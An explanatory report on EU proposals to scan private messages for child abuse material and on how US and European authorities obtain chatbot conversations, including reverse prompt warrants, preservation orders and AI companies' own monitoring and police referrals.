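Child-protection groups argue that a victim is harmed again each time somebody passes on a recording of the abuse. Much of the traffic consists of copies. Facebook said in 2021 that over 90% of the child exploitation content it had reported in two months of the previous year was identical or visually similar to earlier material, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. Matching can therefore remove much of this material with few mistakes. But because so many reports concern copies, a large number of reports does not mean police have found many children in danger.

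The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles one of the fingerprint lists, considers matching effective and compatible with privacy, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A coalition of children's rights groups wants EU law to permit voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. Several governments agree, because while an adult is still persuading a child to meet him, there is no image to match.

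The best evidence that scanning matters to investigators comes from its interruption. In December 2020 a change in EU privacy law made voluntary scanning of messages legally doubtful, and Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. According to NCMEC, reports relating to the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. The drop presumably reflected less detection rather than less offending, but it doesn't show how many of the lost reports would have led to an arrest or a rescue. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that when the legal basis lapsed again in 2026, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern and stressed how important the material was to criminal investigations.

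Some of the supporters' evidence is a better argument for searching public posts than for scanning private messages. At a meeting in November 2026, Spain's representative pointed out that Spanish civil society groups had found more than a thousand abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find them, the company could have found them without opening private messages. Searching public posts is much less controversial, and even the Council's lawyers have no objection to companies doing it voluntarily.

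### The legal objections

The Council's own lawyers have been a serious obstacle to scanning private messages. In an opinion of 26 April 2023, which soon leaked, the Council Legal Service warned member governments that the proposed detection orders might violate the essence of the right to privacy. It relied on earlier judgments about communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when. The EU's Court of Justice had allowed governments to make companies keep such data on everyone only to protect national security, not to fight even serious crime. Searching the content of everyone's messages intrudes further, so the lawyers thought the court was unlikely to accept it for a criminal offence. They suggested limiting orders to people reasonably suspected of a connection with abuse.

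Making the scanning voluntary has not ended the objections. It lets the company decide instead of the state, which gives users no more say. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the Legal Service also objected to the compromise under discussion in June 2026, because it still involved a general search of personal communications. Even the preamble to the temporary rules that permit voluntary scanning acknowledges that it interferes with the privacy of all users of a service.

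Critics also cite *Podchasov v. Russia*, a February 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information for decrypting the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for their end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained that the order endangered his privacy too. The court agreed, and found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if it meant weakening encryption for all users. It also condemned Russian law for making companies store everyone's messages and for giving the security services access without adequate safeguards.

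The judgment bears more directly on capability duties than on detection orders. Russia wanted messages from six named people, and the court found a violation because the company would have had to weaken everyone else's security to comply. A government that favours client-side scanning can argue that scanning leaves the encryption mathematically intact, and that Russia's safeguards were exceptionally poor. A British or EU law with independent judges would be a harder case, and the court has not yet decided one.

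The same court has held that privacy has limits. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish confidentiality rules prevented the police from identifying the poster. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the child. Supporters of scanning can fairly conclude that a state may not treat confidentiality as absolute. But the police were looking for the author of one advertisement, so the ruling is a stronger argument for access orders than for searching everyone's messages.

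### The technical objections

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. No employee would see anything until an account had about thirty matches, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks outside programmers had extracted the image-fingerprinting software from iPhones and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It dropped the plan in December 2022.

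Fourteen security researchers, many of whom had also worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, responded to Apple's plan with *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), the most detailed criticism of the technique. They describe client-side scanning as bulk interception moved onto people's own devices. Unlike a wiretap, a scanner on a phone could reach photos and notes that its owner never sends to anyone. Apple's design covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but Apple could later change that setting.

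Users also cannot tell what the scanner is looking for. Nobody can publish a list of abuse images, and a fingerprint of a political leaflet looks like any other. A government could demand additions to the list, or a hacker could make them. Putting the scanner on every phone also gives offenders a copy to experiment with. They can alter an illegal image until it no longer matches, or make an innocent-looking one that does and send it to someone they want to frame.

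Levy and Robinson, the two British officials behind the "ghost" proposal, disagreed in a 2022 paper. They saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be made safe in many situations, and thought that several independent child-protection bodies could vouch for the list. Apple had planned something similar, accepting only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. Such checks are a good safeguard against one government quietly adding a leaflet to the list. They don't help if parliaments openly vote to add terrorist propaganda, or if the scanning uses classifiers, which have no list to check.

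Supporters also point out that phones already scan for viruses and that some apps check links for fraud, but those checks warn the user and do not report her to the police. Researchers have kept opposing general scanning in a series of open letters. Nearly 600 signed the latest, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former Pirate member of the European Parliament, has led much of the campaign against the law.

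### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. According to the Council of the EU's (2026) summary for negotiators, the Parliament would keep compulsory detection orders, but a judge could issue one only for individual users or a group, such as the subscribers to a channel. There would have to be reasonable grounds to suspect them of a link with abuse material, "even an indirect one". The orders would not cover grooming or end-to-end encrypted messages.

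Governments needed two more years to agree. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states, and five countries failed to broker a deal before Denmark succeeded, according to Euronews (2025). Denmark had tried to revive compulsory scanning, even of encrypted services, but resistance from Germany and others made agreement impossible, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. On 26 November 2025 the governments settled on a text that contains no detection orders and would permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. Compulsory scanning could return, because the text would oblige the Commission to reconsider it within three years of the law's entry into force. Denmark presented the new approach to the other governments as "a stepping stone for further work", according to a Council of the EU note.

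Voluntary scanning needs permission because EU law has protected the confidentiality of messages on such services since December 2020. A temporary exemption allowed it from August 2021, and the Commission wanted to extend this to April 2028. Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would carry on scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports. Meister considers this illegal. The companies' decision to continue also means that the 2026 lapse, unlike the one in 2020, cannot show what happens to investigations when the big companies stop scanning.

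The governments then revived the exemption by adopting their own position on a proposal that the Parliament had already voted down, a step the presidency called unprecedented in the circumstances. This sent the proposal to a second reading, where opponents need a majority of all the Parliament's members, not just of those voting, to reject or amend a text. The Parliament passed it on 9 July with an added exclusion for encrypted messages, and the Council gave final approval on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

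The exclusion covers messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend it to client-side scanning, which examines messages just before the app encrypts them. A company that chose to scan such messages would have no exemption from the confidentiality rules.

| | Commission proposal, 2022 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Council's position, 2025 | Temporary rules, to April 2028 |
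|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is scanning compulsory? | Yes, under a detection order | Yes, under a detection order | No | No |
| Whose messages? | Everyone's on the service, or on part of it | Individuals or groups with a suspected link to abuse material | Any user's, as the company decides | Any user's, as the company decides |
| What material? | Known, new and grooming | Known and new | Known, new and grooming | Known, new and grooming |
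| Who approves each search? | A court or independent authority | A court | Nobody | Nobody, though the company must consult the data protection authority about its technology |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Covered | Excluded | No duty to decrypt or create access | Excluded |

### What is still in dispute

Since December 2025 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission have been negotiating the permanent law in three-way meetings (trilogues). In May 2026 Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, tried to combine the two approaches. Its draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let companies scan private content voluntarily and let authorities issue detection orders for specific users. An order would require "clear indications" connecting the users with abuse, such as reports from other users, and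 they must have used the service for that abuse within the past year. They would not have to be criminal suspects.

The same document records a provisional agreement to leave encrypted content out of the law, so that neither orders nor voluntary searches would apply to it. Less than a month later, in a progress report of 22 June, the Council of the EU described the law as covering encrypted communications, but without any duty to decrypt them or create access to them. WhatsApp could not use the law to justify client-side scanning under the first description, whereas under the second the law could not force WhatsApp to scan but might allow it to do so voluntarily.

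Negotiators made little progress on private messages in the autumn. At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, they discussed requiring companies to submit "search plans", which would apparently describe the technology they would use and their precautions against errors. A proposed compromise would have aimed searches at specific parts of a service "or, where possible, individual users", according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). The governments feared that narrower searches would detect less material than is detected now. Ireland, which took over the presidency in July, has no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. The Swedish campaigner Alexandersson found this in the presidency's own account of the meeting (*Chat Control 2*, 2026).

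A German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows why the governments have trouble compromising. At least nine want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary refuse to give up searches for grooming. The Parliament's negotiators insist that searches target specific users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that courts would strike down any text permitting mass surveillance. According to the cable, Ireland considered bypassing the negotiators and taking the matter to the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, but Ireland denied having contacted them.

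The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December. Reuter (2026) covered the meeting that afternoon in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, but gave no result and thought it far from certain that the talks would end on schedule. The package under discussion would combine voluntary scanning with wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft objected that adopting both mass surveillance and targeted measures is not a compromise between them. The German Bar Association warned that Ireland also wanted to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could permit client-side scanning after all. If the talks fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, remain in force until April 2028.

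### Choices that any scanning law must make

Much of this dispute would arise for any service that handles private conversations. Governments doubt that the Parliament's targeted orders would add much, since the police can already demand a suspect's data and examine it themselves. A general search could also find someone like Martin, whom nobody suspects yet, but the Council's lawyers believe the courts will reject a search that examines everyone. Limiting a search to "part of a service" helps if that part is a forum where people trade abuse images, but does very little if it is every photo that anyone sends.

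The Parliament wants a judge to approve searches, while Cyprus suggested that an independent agency might be enough. An agency may know more about the technology, but a judge is usually better protected from political pressure. Either is useful only if there is something specific to examine. A judge can look at the evidence against a single user and refuse the search, but if the search covers forty million people, she can do little more than study error rates and decide whether the law permits it.

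When a search is restricted to known material, false accusations stay rare and people who have seen the image decide what is illegal. But such a search misses children whose abuse nobody has yet discovered. Lawmakers who want to find those children have to accept classifiers, which put many more innocent people under review. A list of fingerprints of known material is little help with most chatbot conversations, because their content is new.

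Whether scanning is compulsory matters more to the company than to the person whose messages it searches. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because providers may choose whether to carry it out. But under a voluntary scheme, people who want privacy can move to services that choose not to scan. Offenders can move too, which gives governments a reason to make scanning compulsory later. Under the temporary rules, a messaging company can leave the scheme by adopting end-to-end encryption. An AI company could try to do the same by running its chatbot in a secure enclave, where the company can't read the conversations, although a law could still require the software inside the enclave to scan them.

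## What can authorities already obtain from AI companies?

Most chatbots do not run in secure enclaves, so investigators can already get a suspect's conversations by serving the company with an access order. In the United States, the main law on such orders is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. It forbids communications companies to disclose what their customers write, but sets out when the government can compel disclosure. The act long predates today's chatbots, so lawyers have had to work out whether it covers them.

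### A 1986 law applied to chatbots

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service, such as an email company, gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service, such as a cloud storage company, offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. One company can be both. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites a court that treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for unopened messages and as computing services for opened ones. A chatbot company plausibly fits both definitions because it carries prompts and replies over the internet, processes them and stores the history.

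It is harder to say whether a chat log holds the "contents" of a communication. Police generally need a warrant to obtain contents, so they must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena can be enough for a customer's name or billing details, and prosecutors can often issue one without a judge.

Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two experts on surveillance law, argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt to a chatbot is contents "even if there is no second party or communicant". *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, by the Stanford scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, draws on case law. Like using a chatbot, visiting a website is an exchange between a person and a computer, and courts have treated it as an electronic communication for over 20 years. They have disagreed more about which parts are contents,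 but search queries and text typed into web forms have qualified, and a prompt closely resembles both. She thinks the chatbot's reply qualifies too, because the Act defines contents as information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning".

If a court rejected this reading, users would lose both the Act's warrant requirement and its ban on companies passing their chats to other people. No reported decision had settled the question when the Colorado Lawyer article appeared in spring 2026. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm's account of a conference panel, reports that the speakers thought the Act probably covers many chatbots but admitted that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

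The question has rarely mattered in practice, because the government has been getting warrants and OpenAI insists on them for user content. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy. According to Pfefferkorn, it requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

### What investigators have asked for

Homeland Security Investigations obtained the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for user data, which asked the company to find a user from his prompt. Agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites for child abuse material. He had told an undercover agent online about some of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The prompts were unrelated to the crime but distinctive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial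 Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date (18 April 2025) and ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to disclose his name, login details, IP addresses and session histories for that month. OpenAI apparently complied with a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, and the government has arrested a suspect.

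The FBI's warrant to xAI was more conventional because investigators already knew whose account they wanted. They obtained the suspect's prompts to Grok. The warrant remains sealed, so nobody outside the case can check which law it was issued under.

Prosecutors in the Palisades fire case allege in charging documents that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. They can use such a question to suggest what he was thinking, but a smoker who had nothing to do with the fire might ask it too. Its value as evidence depends heavily on when he asked it and on the rest of the evidence.

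Police sometimes get chats without involving the AI company. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect agreed to a search of his phone and gave officers the passcode. They found a chat in which he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

Defendants have had little success keeping their chats from prosecutors. In June 2026 a man named Kim, charged with securities fraud in Manhattan, challenged a warrant to OpenAI, arguing that his chats would reveal privileged work with his lawyer. Inner City Press (2026) reported that Judge Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. She then refused to quash the warrant, though Kim can still claim privilege over particular items (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). Earlier that year another Manhattan judge held that attorney-client privilege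 did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Prosecutors may therefore be able to use what people tell a chatbot about their legal troubles as evidence against them.

### Does the Constitution also require a warrant?

Congress could amend the SCA, and the statute does not bar courts from using evidence that the police obtain by violating it. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, would protect users more securely. The government's main argument against applying it is the third-party doctrine. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not reasonably expect privacy in records he had voluntarily shared with the bank, and in 1979 it extended this to the telephone numbers a person dials. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave every chat log on a company's servers without Fourth Amendment protection.

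Courts have since made large exceptions. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails stored with a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it also needs one for a week or more of the location records that phone companies collect. On 29 June 2026, the Court decided a case about Google.

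The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say whose phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, including outside the area. Google then named three users whom the police had picked from the nine, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

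In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan's opinion rejected the argument that two hours of location data was too little to count. It also rejected the third-party argument, because Chatrie had not "truly shared" his movements in the normal sense of wanting Google to see or use them. She compared the records to a personal journal, and to the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on Google's servers but reasonably regard as their own.

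Suarez and Mieczkowski consider a chat log the purest example of such a private record. They warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, since it concerned location, and recommend combining it with *Warshak*, which concerned what people write. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT does want OpenAI's computers to process it, and the government could argue that this makes chatbots different. But wanting software to answer a question is hardly the same as wanting the company's staff to read it, let alone the police. The *Chatrie* opinion also says that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

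The government's position therefore looks weak, though no binding decision on chatbots has tested it. Lawyers disagree about how far *Chatrie* goes. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest expansion of *Carpenter*, while Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". The Perkins Coie panel thought users might have a weaker claim if their chatbot passes data to plug-ins and AI agents run by several other companies.

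### Finding a person from a prompt

The Homeland Security warrant was what lawyers call a reverse prompt warrant, which investigators use to find out who entered a known prompt. It was narrow enough to identify a single account, but Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can probably also list every account that entered a particular prompt. OpenAI's policy requires that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but it is unclear how OpenAI would apply this to a warrant that matches hundreds of people.

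Suppose the police hear a rumour that someone will attack the warehouse where Martin, the invented user, used to work, but they have no name because his sister never calls. They could ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who recently asked when shifts change there. The list would include Martin, but also job applicants, delivery drivers and a man who wanted to pick up his wife from work. If the police also requested those users' chats, they would learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

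Google's experience suggests that such requests can multiply quickly. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has also received warrants to identify everyone who searched for certain words. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 demand for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before somebody planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one as "grossly overbroad".

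*Chatrie* strengthens the case that police need a warrant for such searches, but leaves open when a judge may grant one. The Supreme Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant described the search precisely enough. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled the last two steps unconstitutional because the police chose whom to investigate further without returning to the magistrate. The police first wanted more data on all 19 users and settled for nine only because Google insisted. An AI company that resisted less, or had fewer lawyers, might have handed over everything the police first asked for.

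*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes three tests that courts might adopt. The strictest would require probable cause to believe that everyone in the group committed the crime, which would rule out most geofence warrants. A looser test, which Justice Kavanaugh raised at the hearing, would require only that everyone probably has evidence to offer, as a suspect or a witness. This makes some sense for a place, because a person standing near a bank may have seen the robber, but it suits prompts badly, because a person who asked about shift times has witnessed nothing. Under the third test, courts would judge each warrant on its facts.

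A warrant as narrow as the one about Sherlock Holmes would probably pass any of these tests. The warehouse warrant would fail the first two and might fail the third. Until higher courts decide, the outcome may depend on where the police apply. A federal appeals court in the South held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of unlimited search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. NACDL, the association of criminal defence lawyers, notes in its advice on *Chatrie* that Colorado's highest court has recognised a privacy interest in search histories, while Pennsylvania's has not. The Colorado court also demanded particular precision because searching for information involves free expression. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to prompts, in which people often explain what they think and why.

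### What happens to deleted chats

Investigators who need time to get a warrant can first ask the company to preserve a user's data. According to Anthropic's account of government requests, US law lets an agency ask for data to be preserved for 90 days, and the company need not disclose anything at that stage. If the police sent such a request on the day Martin's sister called, they could still get his chat with a warrant two months later, even if he had since deleted it.

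Civil lawsuits can similarly affect people who have no connection to the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this meant keeping billions of conversations against its users' wishes. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place, reasoning that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

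The order covered deleted and "temporary" conversations, so OpenAI's usual 30-day limit did not apply to them for several months. The court later scaled the order back, but the data already saved remained available for use in the lawsuit. The order to hand over 20 million conversations followed in December 2025. Within three months there were demands for more, and *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* puts the number at 108 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names protects people only partly, since they often describe their jobs, illnesses and families in the conversations.

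The litigation also shows that an American court can, without a new statute, make an AI company keep data it would otherwise delete. The order resembled a capability duty in this respect, but it was temporary, was made for a particular lawsuit and applied to text that OpenAI could already read. It did not require OpenAI to redesign anything.

An ordinary litigant has a harder time getting chats from the company. The SCA makes no exception for civil subpoenas, so if it covers chatbots, a husband in a divorce case cannot subpoena OpenAI for his wife's conversations. He can still ask the court to make her export them, because they are under her control. The publishers were in a different position because they were suing OpenAI itself over what its product had written.

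### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes the number of government requests for user data every six months on its *Trust & transparency* page. "Content" means prompts, replies and uploaded files, while "non-content" means details such as a user's name or email address. In an emergency request, an agency asks for data without an order because someone may be in danger.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
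|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total and the number of content requests both grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received no government requests of these kinds in the first half of 2025. It publishes national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

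These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users. They understate how often chats become evidence, because they leave out conversations that the police find on a suspect's phone. But if governments worldwide asked OpenAI for content only 146 times in six months, a capability duty that removed the option of private chatbots for everyone would, so far, protect a fairly small number of investigations. A supporter of such a duty can fairly answer that the number is growing fast and that some of the investigations concern very serious crimes.

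### How European authorities reach the same data

European police often need data from a company in another country, because the best-known chatbot companies are American and several run their European business from Ireland. Under the European Investigation Order, a request through another EU country's authorities could take up to 120 days. Requests to the United States under mutual assistance treaties could take longer.

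The EU's e-evidence regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, has offered a quicker route since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. An authority in one member state can send a production order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another, and the company must normally answer within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. For content, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In many cases the authority must also notify the country where the company is based, which can refuse the order on limited grounds. A preservation order can require the company to keep data for 60 days while the authority prepares its request.

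Chatbots fit the European definitions about as awkwardly as the American ones. The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. It also covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot company could argue that it sells answers rather than storage, but this would be hard to maintain for a product that keeps years of conversations, accepts uploaded files and uses earlier conversations to answer new questions.

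An American company might also object that the SCA forbids it to give the contents of communications to a foreign government. Under the regulation, if the authority insists on its order, a court in that authority's own country has to review the conflict.

### Only what the company has and can read

The European regulation applies to data the company already stores when the order arrives, and its preamble says it creates no duty to decrypt. The SCA likewise lets the government demand stored records without obliging companies to create them. Each of these powers therefore depends on what data the company has chosen to keep and whether the company can read it.

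Google has shown how much difference that choice makes. It was the main company answering geofence warrants, but in July 2025 it moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The Supreme Court ruled on these warrants only after that change. An AI company could do something similar by deleting conversations sooner, storing them only on users' phones or offering operator-blind chat. A warrant might then produce a name and a payment record, but not the conversation.

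Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to learn from Google, but governments may draw the opposite conclusion from Google's example. She quotes Jackie O'Neil, a Harvard law student who wrote about geofence warrants in 2025, as saying that police are "at the mercy of large private companies" unless the law can make those companies retain or organise their data. O'Neil was describing a protection for users, but legislators who want a capability duty could cite the same fact to justify it.

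## What do AI companies monitor, and what do they report to the police?

An access order helps only once investigators are already looking into a person or a crime. AI companies can notice someone earlier because they check conversations for prohibited use without a police request. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In the first six months of the year, governments asked it for the content of conversations 146 times. OpenAI may count referrals and requests differently, but it now seems to refer users to the police more often than the police request their chats.

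### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors conversations. Software checks what users write and how they behave. It searches for blocked terms, compares files with fingerprints of known material, and uses AI models to assess whether a conversation breaks the rules. When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, have the user banned or refer the case for a deeper investigation.

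Few cases reach that last stage. The investigators score the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI does not report most bans, including bans for violence, to the police, and banned users can appeal.

OpenAI's wording on police referrals has become firmer. In 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, which angered many users, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. By April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement". However, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT points those users to crisis services instead, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if they have linked their accounts.

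American law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, the clearing house that also receives reports from messaging services. OpenAI says its reports may include the illegal content and information about the user. These reports far outnumber referrals for violence. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent about 75,000 of them in the first half of that year, up from fewer than 1,000 in the same months of 2024.

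Anthropic has described a similar system of classifiers and account bans, but it is less open about when it calls the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. As the title suggests, the company's staff made the decision, not the chatbot.

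Google relies on a policy that covers all its products. It allows the company to give a government agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm, with school shootings and bomb threats as examples. Google also tells users of its chatbot Gemini that human reviewers read some conversations. OpenAI gives a short formula for when it would call the police, Google gives a general emergency rule, and Anthropic says very little about it.

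### Patterns across many conversations

Companies also want to know how people use their chatbots without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic published an early tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. Anthropic's model Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups that come from too few users and finally checks for any remaining private details. An analyst can see, for example, that many people want help with their tax returns, but can't see the returns themselves.

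Anthropic has used Clio to catch abuse that no single chat would reveal, such as a network of accounts using nearly identical prompts to produce spam for search engines. It has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. In September 2025 OpenAI and outside economists published a comparable study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which software classified so that the researchers did not have to read them. Google researchers went further the same year with Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one conversation can change the published result only slightly.

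These tools reduce what employees see, but software still has to process every conversation, so the company must hold the text in readable form. They are also poorly suited to finding someone like Martin, the invented user who told a chatbot he would attack his former colleagues. Clio discards rare subjects to protect the people who raise them, and a plan to attack one particular warehouse is extremely rare.

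Pattern-finding works better against organised campaigns, which make up most of what the companies' threat reports describe. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to a supposed Israeli think tank, whose website contained copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that made Russia look good. OpenAI banned the accounts behind the campaign, which seems to have reached few people. In a more serious case in 2025, Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts and informed victims and authorities.

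Both are reasonable arguments for monitoring, and a company that couldn't read any chats would have had more trouble finding either campaign. But the companies choose which successes to publish, and they can't report the campaigns they missed. The harm to privacy also depends on what is being monitored. An influence operation produces text for strangers to read, whereas a person who tells a chatbot about his rage usually thinks he is talking in private.

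### When may an American company call the police?

The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing what customers write has an exception for emergencies. A company may disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". The Act does not require the company to report the danger, and a company that reports a harmless user has not violated the Act if it honestly believed there was an emergency.

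Congress broadened this exception in 2002. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in "immediate" danger, but the 2002 version dropped the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. OpenAI requires an imminent risk before it reports a user, which is arguably stricter than the law, so it could report more users without any change to the statute. If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, it would not restrict these reports at all.

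The police can also ask for data under the same exception. OpenAI's (2025) policy requires them to describe the emergency, explain why they have no time to get a warrant and say how the data would avert the harm. OpenAI normally tells users about a government demand before it discloses anything, but it may choose not to if telling them could endanger someone.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

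In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After a reviewer examined the account, OpenAI banned it. The company's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that OpenAI had considered referring the case to the police but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself.

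After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and regular checks on how sensitive the automated filters were.

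O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to several months before her letter, so OpenAI may have adopted them before the attack. If it did, checking old bans against them could have led the company to report the account to police in time. O'Leary does not mention such a check in the letter.

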